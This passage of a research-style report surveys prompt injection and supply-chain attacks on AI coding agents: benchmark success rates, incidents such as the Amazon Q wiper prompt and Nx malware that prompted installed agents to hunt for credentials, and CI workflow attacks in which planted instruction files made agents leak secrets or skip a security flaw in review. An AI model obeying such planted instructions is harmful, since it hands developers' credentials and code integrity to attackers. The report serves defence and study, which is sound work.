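With every agent and model, attacks succeeded most often during test runs. The gap was large in Codex but small in OpenCode, where the success rate was 13.1% for test runs and 12.2% for setup. The added danger of test runs is therefore well supported for Codex and less certain elsewhere. There are also newer models now. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September.

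### What model developers report

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results are mostly from tests of indirect prompt injection, and there is little information in them about cases where an agent runs a poisoned test suite because its user asked it to.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a test using Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then used it on the newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting.

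| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with any success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with any success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

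Counting by attempt gives a very different impression from counting by scenario. With probes, Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts, yet a persistent attacker still got through in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Greater capability also did not mean greater resistance. Fable 5.1 was the most capable model in the table, but attempts against it succeeded about 30 times as often as attempts against Sonnet 5. Shade's training may explain part of that difference, since attacks developed on older models may not work equally well on each of their successors.

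Fable 5.1 looks much safer in a second test in the same card. This test, Gray Swan's benchmark, uses 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions and selected because they worked on several models. With 15 attempts and no probes, attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios succeeded 0.3% of the time. But in roughly half of the coding runs, a safety classifier had handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure describes the service customers use more than the new model alone. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar patterns and still fall for new ones.

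Results for the same model can change when the test changes. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, quoted a 0.41% success rate for adaptive coding attacks on Fable 5. The September card lists a rate of 9.70%, or 2.42% with probes. The test had changed by then, so the increase is not evidence that Fable 5 had become easier to attack. For the same reason, the 0% that VentureBeat reported for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment is not evidence of a trend. When that model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts.

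OpenAI's figure for an earlier coding model comes from a milder test. According to the *GPT-5-Codex system card*, from September 2025, the model ignored 98% of prompt injections during coding tasks. Some injections told it to abandon its task or to end with a set phrase. Passing such a test does not necessarily show that a model would protect a developer's secrets from a determined attacker.

None of this contradicts the 45.5% that CIPR measured on the task route, when Codex ran tests. Anthropic's figures are also one release old, because the company announced its next models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

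### From test rates to real risk

CIPR's results can give a team a rough estimate of its exposure. Suppose that half of the tasks it gives its agents involve running tests, 20% are setup, 15% are new features and 15% are bug fixes. Weighting each attack success rate by its share of the work gives:

0.50 × 45.5% + 0.20 × 24.9% + 0.15 × 14.8% + 0.15 × 8.6% ≈ 31%

Nearly three quarters of this risk comes from the test runs, so the team would gain most by isolating those. The 31% applies to one task in an already poisoned repository, done by an agent that behaves like Codex with GPT-5.4. Developers usually do many tasks in the same project. If the tasks were independent, the attacker would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in five tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because malicious code that fails once on a given machine will often fail there again for the same reason.

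The team's own precautions would also change the estimate. CIPR let the agent act without approval and allowed the secret to reach the attacker's server. A sandbox that blocked unknown network addresses would have stopped many of the thefts, whatever the model did. On the other hand, CIPR tested only theft, not sabotage or lasting control of the machine. It also left out MCP servers and used only genuine skills. It did not test malicious skills or agents in CI pipelines, which other researchers have tested separately.

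A more serious limitation is that the attacker in CIPR did not adapt. The malicious code was a simple, publicly documented command, and it was in plain view half of the time. An attacker who studied how agents detect such code would presumably do better. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) reports that even commercial agents often failed on 384 adaptively poisoned repositories.

Anthropic's test with Shade includes an attacker that learns, but Anthropic describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they are more likely to get caught if they try repeatedly. These differences are a fair reason not to treat the result of 31 out of 40 scenarios as a forecast. They matter less for popular coding agents, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise in private before publishing anything.

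Benchmarks of this kind can't measure how common poisoned repositories are, because the researchers poison every project themselves. That frequency matters more than any difference between models. The team in the example would suffer about three successful attacks per 100,000 tasks if one task in 10,000 took place in a poisoned project, and about 310 if one in 100 did.

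## What have real attacks on developers and their agents done?

In published incidents between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers altered two editor extensions, published malicious versions of a build tool, and planted malware in other people's repositories in two campaigns. These incidents cannot show how common poisoned repositories are, because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

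### Amazon Q: a prompt to delete files

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to the Visual Studio Code editor as an extension. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the extension's public source repository. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0 and sent it to users, according to a security bulletin from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

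The code contained a prompt that told Amazon Q to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, virtual servers and user accounts, and described this as cleaning, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The code started when the extension launched and was supposed to call Amazon Q's separate command-line tool, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*.

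The attacker's code passed through Amazon's release process. AWS inspected it and found that a syntax error by the attacker had stopped it from executing, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The malicious release followed on 17 July. AWS confirmed that an attacker had submitted pull requests and used a token, but the claim about admin credentials comes from the attacker.

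SC Media also reported more than 964,000 installations of the extension. That figure covers the extension's whole history, so it is a poor guide to how many people received version 1.84.0. Nobody can know whether the prompt would have worked, because no model ever received it. Amazon Q might have refused to delete a user's cloud accounts, or asked for confirmation first.

### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agents

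The next attack, a month later, did run on developers' machines. Nx is a popular build system distributed through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows and stole a token for publishing to npm. BeyondMachines reported that the flaw had been in the workflow only since 21 August 2025. Five days later the attackers used the token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package, along with malicious versions of some plugins.

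An install script ran the malware as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. The malware searched the machine for credentials and posted them to a new repository under the victim's GitHub account, according to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. These repositories were public, so anyone who found one could read the credentials in it.

Some victims may not have chosen to install anything. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that on 27 August the Nx team discovered that its Visual Studio Code extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically. The team released an update without that feature five hours later.

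According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the malware's install script also checked the machine for command-line agents for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to help look for valuable files. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, called this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. The security researcher Paul McCarty compared it to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine.

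An agent suits this purpose because it can search from a description, such as anything that looks like a wallet or a key, while a conventional search program needs a list of file names or patterns. The agent can also try another folder if the first is empty. Because the request is in ordinary English, a scanner that looks for known malicious code may not recognise it.

It is unclear how much the agents contributed to the theft. BeyondMachines reported that researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. These totals do not separate what the agents found from what the script collected by itself, and an agent could have refused the request. The case is good evidence that attackers will try to use installed agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents made the theft worse.

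On 28 August, according to Safety, attackers used the stolen tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts, make some private repositories public and rename them. Strumpflohner says the malicious packages had been available for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five.

### Miasma: from installing a package to opening a project

In mid-May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP released the code of a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. A variant named Miasma appeared within weeks, according to The Hacker News (2026). It first spread through npm packages published by the software company Red Hat. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reported on 2 June that Miasma had compromised more than 90 package versions in that attack. They found that it had abused a legitimate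 publishing workflow, so the malicious code had authentic signatures.

Three days later, after detecting signs of Miasma, GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to its parent company, Microsoft, within 105 seconds (Jones, 2026, *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*). The repositories included Durable Task, a framework with versions in several programming languages, and projects on search with OpenAI models and on fine-tuning language models. Pipelines that depended on them stopped working.

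The Red Hat packages could infect a developer who installed them. The Microsoft repositories could infect a developer who just cloned one and opened it in a coding agent, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. The worm then collected credentials for npm, GitHub and several cloud services, and used them to commit itself to every repository the victim could change. *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* summarises a report by the software company Cloudsmith, which listed Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the targeted tools.

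This was a move from the task route to the settings route. Common precautions such as delaying new package versions, scanning them or turning off install scripts don't help if the malware starts before anybody installs a package. Opening a project just to inspect it can be enough to start the malware, as with the pull request in Immersive Labs' example.

The change also gave the worm more ways to spread. It can infect a repository with the access of an ordinary contributor who can commit changes, whereas infecting a package requires credentials to publish a release, which few people on a project have.

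Describing the trigger as cloning and opening a repository leaves out the trust prompt. In February, Microsoft (2026) had described a similar method in an earlier campaign against developers, in which several malicious repositories contained an editor task that ran as soon as a developer opened the folder and trusted it. Other repositories relied on different everyday actions, but all of them fetched the attacker's code and ran it in memory. A prompt offers little protection when the project comes from Microsoft, because most developers would reasonably trust it. Those who had already trusted a clean copy might not see a prompt at all.

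The 73 repositories probably did not all contain the worm. The figure is the number that GitHub disabled, and Jones called the infections suspected, although several headlines described the repositories as hit or compromised. GitHub disabled them in under two minutes, which suggests an automated rule. Such a rule could easily have included clean projects because they belonged to the same organisation as an infected one or shared an account with it. According to Expert Insights, Microsoft later said that the repositories had been restored after review, but that does not show whether they were already clean or had to be cleaned first.

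According to Jones, GitHub took 105 seconds to disable the repositories. The Next Web described this as the time GitHub took to contain the attack, but developers cannot tell from it how long the malicious files had been available beforehand.

The point of entry is uncertain too. An attacker had already used stolen Microsoft credentials to attack Durable Task in May, and McCarty pointed out that the project was also at the centre of the June takedown. "That is the same wound reopening," he told The Hacker News, suggesting that the attacker had never lost access. Cloudsmith also thought it likely that Microsoft had not replaced all the stolen credentials. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reported it as an allegation. The attacker cannot be identified from the worm alone,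 because TeamPCP had made the original code available to everyone.

Nobody has published how many developers opened an infected copy. Microsoft notified affected customers and said it would contact others if its investigation found that they needed to take further action.

### GhostAction: from the pipeline to the developer's machine

GhostAction began in 2025 as an attack on CI pipelines. The attackers took over GitHub accounts and added a workflow, which defines an automated job. It looked like a security measure but sent the project's secrets to a server the attackers controlled. GitGuardian, the security company that discovered the campaign, counted 327 affected users, 817 repositories and 3,325 stolen secrets.

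The campaign returned in October 2026. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reports that it reached hundreds of repositories and now sought cloud and AI credentials in source code and its history. *Два взломанных аккаунта — сотни заражённых проектов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, traces this wave to two hijacked accounts. The malicious workflow downloaded each project's full git history and searched every branch for forgotten tokens. Developers who accidentally commit a password often delete it in the next commit, but git keeps the earlier version.

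GitHub took steps to stop the workflow from running, and the attackers adapted. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes two new methods, citing research by the threat intelligence platform OpenSourceMalware. In one, the attackers sent an open-source maintainer a fake GitHub alert about a login from Moscow. A link in the alert led to a fake login page that captured the maintainer's password and one-time code, and silently gave the attackers' app permission to change repositories and workflows.

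The attackers' other method was to plant a credential-stealing program, disguised as a font file, in 94 repositories. A Visual Studio Code task started the program automatically. It targeted credentials for AWS, GitHub, remote login and AI services, according to the Japanese security report *GhostActionがGitHubの94リポジトリに認証情報窃取マルウェアを混入、偽フォントとVS Code自動タスクを悪用* (三村, 2026).

As with Miasma, the malware now started when someone opened a project. A malicious workflow can reach the secrets a project has given its pipeline, and the runner is often a temporary machine that disappears after the job, whereas a developer's laptop stays in use and holds credentials for many projects. The stealer remained on developers' machines after the malicious workflow was gone, so a maintainer who cleaned the repository had not necessarily solved the problem for colleagues who had already opened it.

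The figure of 94 is a count of repositories, and there is no public count of infected machines or stolen credentials for this stage. OpenSourceMalware's evidence of phishing concerns a message to one maintainer. It also found a web address that imitated GitLab, another code-hosting service, but could not connect it to GhostAction.

None of this required an AI agent, since a developer using Visual Studio Code without any AI features could have triggered the same task. Agents matter here mainly because their users have AI credentials to steal, and because people who delegate work to agents may open more unfamiliar projects than they otherwise would.

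### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026 an attacker placed modified copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that provides computing for AI models.

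According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from storage that the two companies shared. The data included coding agent traces, or records of agents' sessions. Most dated from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. A small number of the traces still contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, and found more material there, including archived source code and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor served its extension marketplace.

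Traces can contain secrets because they record the files and command output that an agent read. Cursor said that traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials from less than 0.01% of customers had been exposed. Those few credentials, which agents had recorded, were enough for the attacker to gain access and poison a tool. In most of the other attacks, the attacker instead poisoned something to obtain credentials.

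The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were exposed, meaning they requested particular cached versions of the extension that day. The number of machines on which the malware achieved anything is probably much smaller.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, reports that the extension collected details including the computer's name, the user's git email address and the names, but not the values, of environment variables (settings that often hold secrets). The extension also added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely, and tried to open a connection for the attacker to log in through. On most machines that last step failed because turning on the remote login service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked. Cursor still advised affected users to replace their credentials and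 warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove the malware.

The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and said Cursor had no evidence that other versions were affected, but the November update added version 2.1.312. A developer running 2.1.312 who relied on the first notice could have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX. The attacker changed only the copies of the extension in Cursor's cache, so the registry never contained the malware. Inspecting the extension's original source would not have revealed the attack, as was also true of the SolarWinds attack.

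Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks disclosed two breaches, one discovered on 6 October and another that began at a cloud provider on 23 October. Investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. Cursor does not say which breach exposed its key, or whether that group also altered the extension. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

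### Did the attackers need to deceive a model?

The table compares how the malicious code started in each case, and what a model had to do for the attack to succeed.

| Attack | What started the malicious code | What a model had to do | What the attacker sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | The extension launching | Carry out the deletion | Destruction of files and cloud resources |
| Nx | Installing a package | Nothing, though installed agents were asked to find files | Credentials and cryptocurrency wallets |
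| Miasma | Installing a package; later, opening a project | Nothing | Credentials and access to more repositories |
| GhostAction | A CI job; later, opening a project | Nothing | Credentials |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | The extension running | Nothing | Remote access to the machine |

All five attacks could start running their code without deceiving a model. Miasma in the Microsoft repositories and the GhostAction stealer used the settings route, and the two altered extensions ran as part of the developer's own tools. The Nx attack is closest to the task route, because a developer or agent would have started the script by installing dependencies.

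Amazon Q was the only case in which the intended damage depended on a model. The malicious code was supposed to call the command-line tool directly, rather than rely on an agent finding a planted instruction while it worked. The Nx malware also called the agents it found directly. Such a request reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so training a model to distrust text in files does not address the problem. The model would have to judge the request by its content, but developers sometimes make similar requests for legitimate reasons, such as asking an agent to delete cloud servers or find where a project keeps its keys.

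Attackers have a practical reason not to depend on models. An install script or editor task does the same thing every time it runs, while a model may refuse the attacker's instructions, misinterpret them or warn the user. When a simple setting can start a program, an attacker gains little by trying to get a model to start it.

Prompt injection is still a problem outside the laboratory. Planted text could steer a model in the CI pipeline of Cline, another coding agent. Five well-known incidents are also a small and biased sample. Credential theft tends to leave traces such as new public repositories, unexpected commits and connections to unfamiliar servers. An instruction file that made an agent write slightly worse code would leave much less evidence.

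### What attackers wanted, and what remains undocumented

The Nx, Miasma and GhostAction attackers all sought credentials, and the Cursor attacker used stolen credentials at nearly every step. Credentials are valuable in themselves, since a cloud key gives access to computing power and a wallet key gives access to money. They also make further attacks possible: stolen tokens let the Nx attackers expose private repositories and let Miasma copy itself into new projects. A developer's machine is therefore a useful target even if the attacker has no interest in the developer's work.

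The Amazon Q attack is the exception because its attacker wanted to destroy data. If the code had worked, victims would probably have noticed within minutes. Credential theft can go unnoticed for much longer, and a victim who finds the malware still has to work out which of their accounts someone else can now use.

No attacker is publicly known to have used a poisoned project to make an agent write a hidden flaw into its user's software. NVIDIA's researchers made Codex do something similar, adding a delay to a program, but that was a staged demonstration. Nor has anyone documented a real attack in which hidden text in a shared rules file, like Pillar Security's, harmed a developer. Either may have happened without being recognized. A deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake, and an investigator who found one would need the agent's session records to show that planted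 instructions had caused it.

The public accounts also omit how often an agent, rather than a person, opened the infected project or installed the malicious package, so they cannot show whether developers who use agents are victims more often than those who don't.

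## How do weaknesses in automated pipelines expose agents?

The Nx attackers stole their publishing token through a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows, and GhostAction's first wave ran as workflows the attackers had added. CI pipelines attract attackers because they run code unattended, often hold the credentials for publishing a release, and can be triggered by strangers. Many projects now also run coding agents in them to review pull requests or sort bug reports. Most of the research concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in CI service.

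### How a workflow gets its access

A workflow file defines jobs and names a trigger, the event that starts them. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, give an example from the drawing program Excalidraw. When someone opens a pull request against the main branch, GitHub starts a fresh runner, which carries out the workflow's only job in two steps. The first copies the code onto the runner, and the second measures the size of the finished program. Each step calls an action, a reusable component published on GitHub. GitHub maintains the copying action, but the measuring action belongs to an individual developer's account, and the workflow passes it the job's access token.

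GitHub creates this token, called GITHUB_TOKEN, for every run so that the job can act on the repository. The token's permissions determine whether it can only read the code or can also push changes, edit issues and create releases. Maintainers can set permissions for a whole workflow or a single job. If they set none, the repository's default applies. *ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) reports that this default allowed both reading and writing until February 2023, when GitHub made it read-only for new repositories. Jobs can also use secrets that maintainers have stored with GitHub, such as cloud keys and tokens for publishing packages.

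The trigger matters as well. Muralee and colleagues list what each one gives a job:

| What starts the workflow | Token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the repository) | Read-only | None |
| The same pull request, through the trigger `pull_request_target` | Repository default | Available |
| A new issue or comment | Repository default | Available |

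The restrictions in the first row let a project test a stranger's code without giving that code access to anything valuable. But some projects want to label outside pull requests automatically or have an AI model review them, which requires a token with write access or a paid API key. The `pull_request_target` trigger provides these and is reasonably safe as long as the workflow never executes anything the contributor wrote. In August 2024, a workflow of the Azure Karpenter Provider, which manages cloud servers, executed code from an untrusted fork in a privileged job, and Fares and colleagues report that the pipeline's credentials leaked.

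An outsider can sometimes attack a pipeline with text alone. If a workflow inserts an issue's title directly into a shell command, the runner may execute part of the title. Developers can prevent this by storing the title in a variable, which the shell treats as a value. *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei et al., 2026) connects the Nx attack to a script that inserted a pull request's title in the same unsafe way.

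Some projects, such as PyTorch, supply their own runners alongside GitHub's temporary ones. The steps within one job share a machine and can interfere with each other, so GitHub's *Secure use* warns that a single compromised action could reach all the repository's secrets and might be able to change its code.

### What movable version tags cost

Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, such as v4, which the action's owner can move to different code at any time. But a commit hash identifies one exact state of the code.

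In March 2025, an attacker used a stolen access token to tamper with tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists the files a change affects. The attacker pointed its existing release tags to malicious code, so projects that had deliberately stayed on an older version were also exposed. According to Kubo and colleagues, the code took secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the workflow's log, which outsiders can usually read if the repository is public.

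Fares and colleagues write that the attack compromised tens of thousands of workflows. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes leaked secrets across thousands of repositories. The larger figure probably includes workflows that used the action but did not run before the tags were repaired. Workflows that had pinned the action to an earlier commit hash kept running the original code.

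A year later, in March 2026, an attacker used the same method on an action from the security company Xygeni. The attacker moved one of the action's tags and gained remote control of the runners for workflows that used that tag.

Pinning an action to a hash locks the action's own code, but that code may call other actions or download programs that can still change. GitHub plans to let workflows lock these indirect dependencies too, according to GitGuardian's *Future of GitHub Actions security*.

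### How common are these weaknesses?

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) studied 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the workflows had write access to the repository, mostly because that was GitHub's default at the time. In 23.7%, anyone who opened a pull request could execute code on the runner. (The paper's introduction gives a count of 146,803 such workflows, which would be about a third.) A project has to run a proposed change to test it, and a pull request from a fork receives neither secrets nor a token that can write, so this is less worrying than the finding that fewer than 2% of repositories followed GitHub's advice to refer to actions by commit hash.

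ARGUS uses taint analysis to find workflows that might execute an outsider's text. It marks data that outsiders control and follows it from step to step to see whether the runner would execute it. Muralee and colleagues applied ARGUS to 2,778,483 workflows and received alerts for 27,465. They checked 5,643 of these by hand and confirmed vulnerabilities in 5,298, including 4,307 that an attacker could use to compromise the repository. Those 4,307 are about one in 650 of the workflows analyzed, but the true share is probably higher because the researchers checked only about a fifth of the alerts.

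By 2025, GitHub had published detailed security advice. Kubo and colleagues studied how many projects followed it by examining 338,812 public repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Of the repositories that used the text of issues or pull requests in a relevant way, 52.9% handled it safely. Only 16.2% of those using third-party actions had pinned them all. That figure overstates the use of hashes, since the researchers also accepted tags from GitHub-verified creators.

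The researchers then surveyed 102 developers. Among those who did not pin actions to a hash, 30.7% considered it unnecessary or too strict, 25.3% cited the upkeep, and 21.3% had never heard of the practice. One developer worried that pinning would keep out security fixes. The concern is valid, but a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot, which the developer didn't know about, can propose each update for someone to review.

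Scanners can look for such weaknesses automatically, but their results differ widely. Fares and colleagues ran nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. The scanners' counts of unpinned dependencies ranged from 2,003 (zizmor) to 11,347 (Scorecard). The researchers also inspected 54 workflows by hand and found at least one weakness in 50. Across seven kinds of weakness, zizmor found 59% of the confirmed cases, but only 23% of its reports were correct. Another scanner, poutine, found only 11% of the cases, but 57% of its reports were correct.

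Ma and colleagues got much better results from zizmor. In their sample of 200 workflow files, 96.8% of its findings were correct and it found 99.1% of the weaknesses. They used a newer version and may also have defined a weakness differently from Fares and colleagues, who judged zizmor against a classification that combined the rules of all nine scanners. A clean result from any one scanner therefore doesn't prove that a workflow is safe.

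Ma and colleagues also used zizmor to check whether security fixes reached older versions of a project, so its accuracy affects their main result. They examined 474,490 release branches, from which projects build the versions they still support. On 47.3% of these branches, the workflow still had a weakness that the maintainers had already fixed on the main branch. Among branches that contained the workflow, the share was 74%. Maintainers can therefore pin actions on the main branch, consider the problem solved, and still build releases with the old workflow.

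### Agents that read strangers' issues

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports GitHub searches showing that, by September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files referred to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini action. These actions start an agent on the runner, where it can use whatever access the job has.

In ordinary script injection, the attacker's text has to work as code, but an agent may act on plain English. Storing the text in a variable therefore no longer helps. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the problem. In prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text enters the prompt and the agent uses its tools on the attacker's behalf. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer,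 and a later step acts on that answer as if it were trustworthy.

OpenAI's repository for Codex had both weaknesses. Any GitHub user could start a workflow there by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title and text into a prompt asking Codex to choose labels, and a second job then used Codex's answer in a command that changed the issue's labels. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

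Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace or their own searches had identified as AI-assisted. Of these, 453 accepted a prompt from the workflow, but only 21 had a setting to control who could start them. They then built TaintAWI, a taint-analysis tool that also treats a model's answer as suspect if the prompt contained an outsider's text. In 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, it reported 519 vulnerabilities. They confirmed 496 by hand, and 343 of those were previously unknown.

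They confirmed these cases by studying the workflows, not by attacking them. Most cases allowed an outsider to influence changes on GitHub, such as labels and comments. A wrong label does little harm, but 307 cases could lead to shell commands or other tool use. Two of the more serious cases received CVE numbers and fixes. They were in nnU-Net, a machine learning project that analyses medical images, and XTuner, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models.

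Vulnerabilities were far more common with some actions than with others. The shares below are calculated from the counts that Wang and colleagues report.

| Action | Setting for who may start it | Workflows examined | Confirmed vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
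| OpenAI's codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two Anthropic actions make the most useful comparison because both run Claude Code. The one without an access setting had a vulnerability rate about 35 times as high as the other's. The setting may not explain the whole difference, since people may use the two actions for different purposes. But maintainers do seem to be much safer when the action restricts access for them. The study found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a prompt and cause an effect. The action's own access control blocked the attack in 335 of them, while checks written by the workflow's author blocked it in only 56 (some had both).

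Wang and colleagues do not count a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions as a defence, since the same model has to interpret both the warning and the attack. They suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the issue's text from the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads that text and could follow instructions in it. They also advise checking the model's answer against a fixed list, which is a stronger defence. If a workflow accepts only existing labels, an attacker can use the answer only to apply the wrong label.

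### Cline: from an issue to a release

Cline, an open-source coding agent, used an AI model to handle issues in its own repository. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Wang and colleagues, citing an analysis by Snyk, describe a chain of attacks that made such a release possible. An attacker could use text in an issue to steer the agent and, through the agent, tamper with the cache of files that GitHub Actions reuses to save time. The release workflow then used the altered files, exposing the means of publishing a package.

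A shared cache connected the workflow that ran Cline's issue-sorting agent to the one that released Cline's software. An agent that sorts issues doesn't need to publish software, and the maintainers could reasonably have thought that theirs couldn't, because the release process was a separate workflow.

### A pull request can bring its own instructions

An agent that reviews a pull request can also receive the attacker's text as project instructions, which carry more authority than other text in the pull request. The workflow usually copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner. If the contributor has added an instruction file, the harness loads it before the review begins, just as it would load the maintainers' own. The contributor can therefore give the agent instructions before the maintainers have accepted the pull request.

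Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, a framework that creates a temporary repository on GitHub, runs a real workflow there, submits an attack and checks the outcome. They tried 11 attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider's agent.

The location of the malicious text made a large difference. Six of the nine models resisted every attempt to steal information or influence a review through the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed both attacks placed in instruction files. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both. All three companies have since released newer models, and the researchers reported the vulnerabilities to them before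 publication, so current results may differ.

One of the two attacks stole credentials. The other used an instruction file to narrow the agent's review so that it missed a security flaw in the proposed code. Claude found the flaw only when the instruction file was absent. This kind of attack is hard to block because the agent runs no suspicious command and only leaves something out of its review.

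Testing on real runners also corrected both underestimates and overestimates of the risk. The researchers compared their results with three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. The best one, AgentDojo, missed 71.4% of the attacks that worked on GitHub, and the other two missed all of them. The simulated machines lacked details such as the credentials that a real runner leaves on disk. One attack on an agent that repairs failed builds worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the job when the attack came from an outsider's fork.

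The researchers then tested defences on nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 9 |
| Do not save the job's token with the copied code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| The three settings above together | 4 | 2 |
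| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 4 | 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |

Not saving the token is the easiest choice because it takes one line in the workflow (`persist-credentials: false`) and had no downside in these tests. Removing Markdown files stopped more attacks because the test's instruction files were in Markdown. But agents also load settings from other types of file, so the list of files to remove would have to grow with each product update. Restricting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, partly because they all came from outsiders, but the project wanted outsiders' contributions reviewed automatically.

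With the three low-effort settings in place, two attacks remained possible. One used the pull request's description to get flawed code approved, and the other ran up the project's model bill by an estimated $1.11 per pull request.

These tests were small, so they are better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often they would work. An attack that failed five times out of five could still have a success rate of up to 43%. The researchers had also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that pull requests from forks could reach its secrets. A project that kept the original trigger would not have exposed its Gemini API key to outsiders in this way.

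### Which settings limit the damage?

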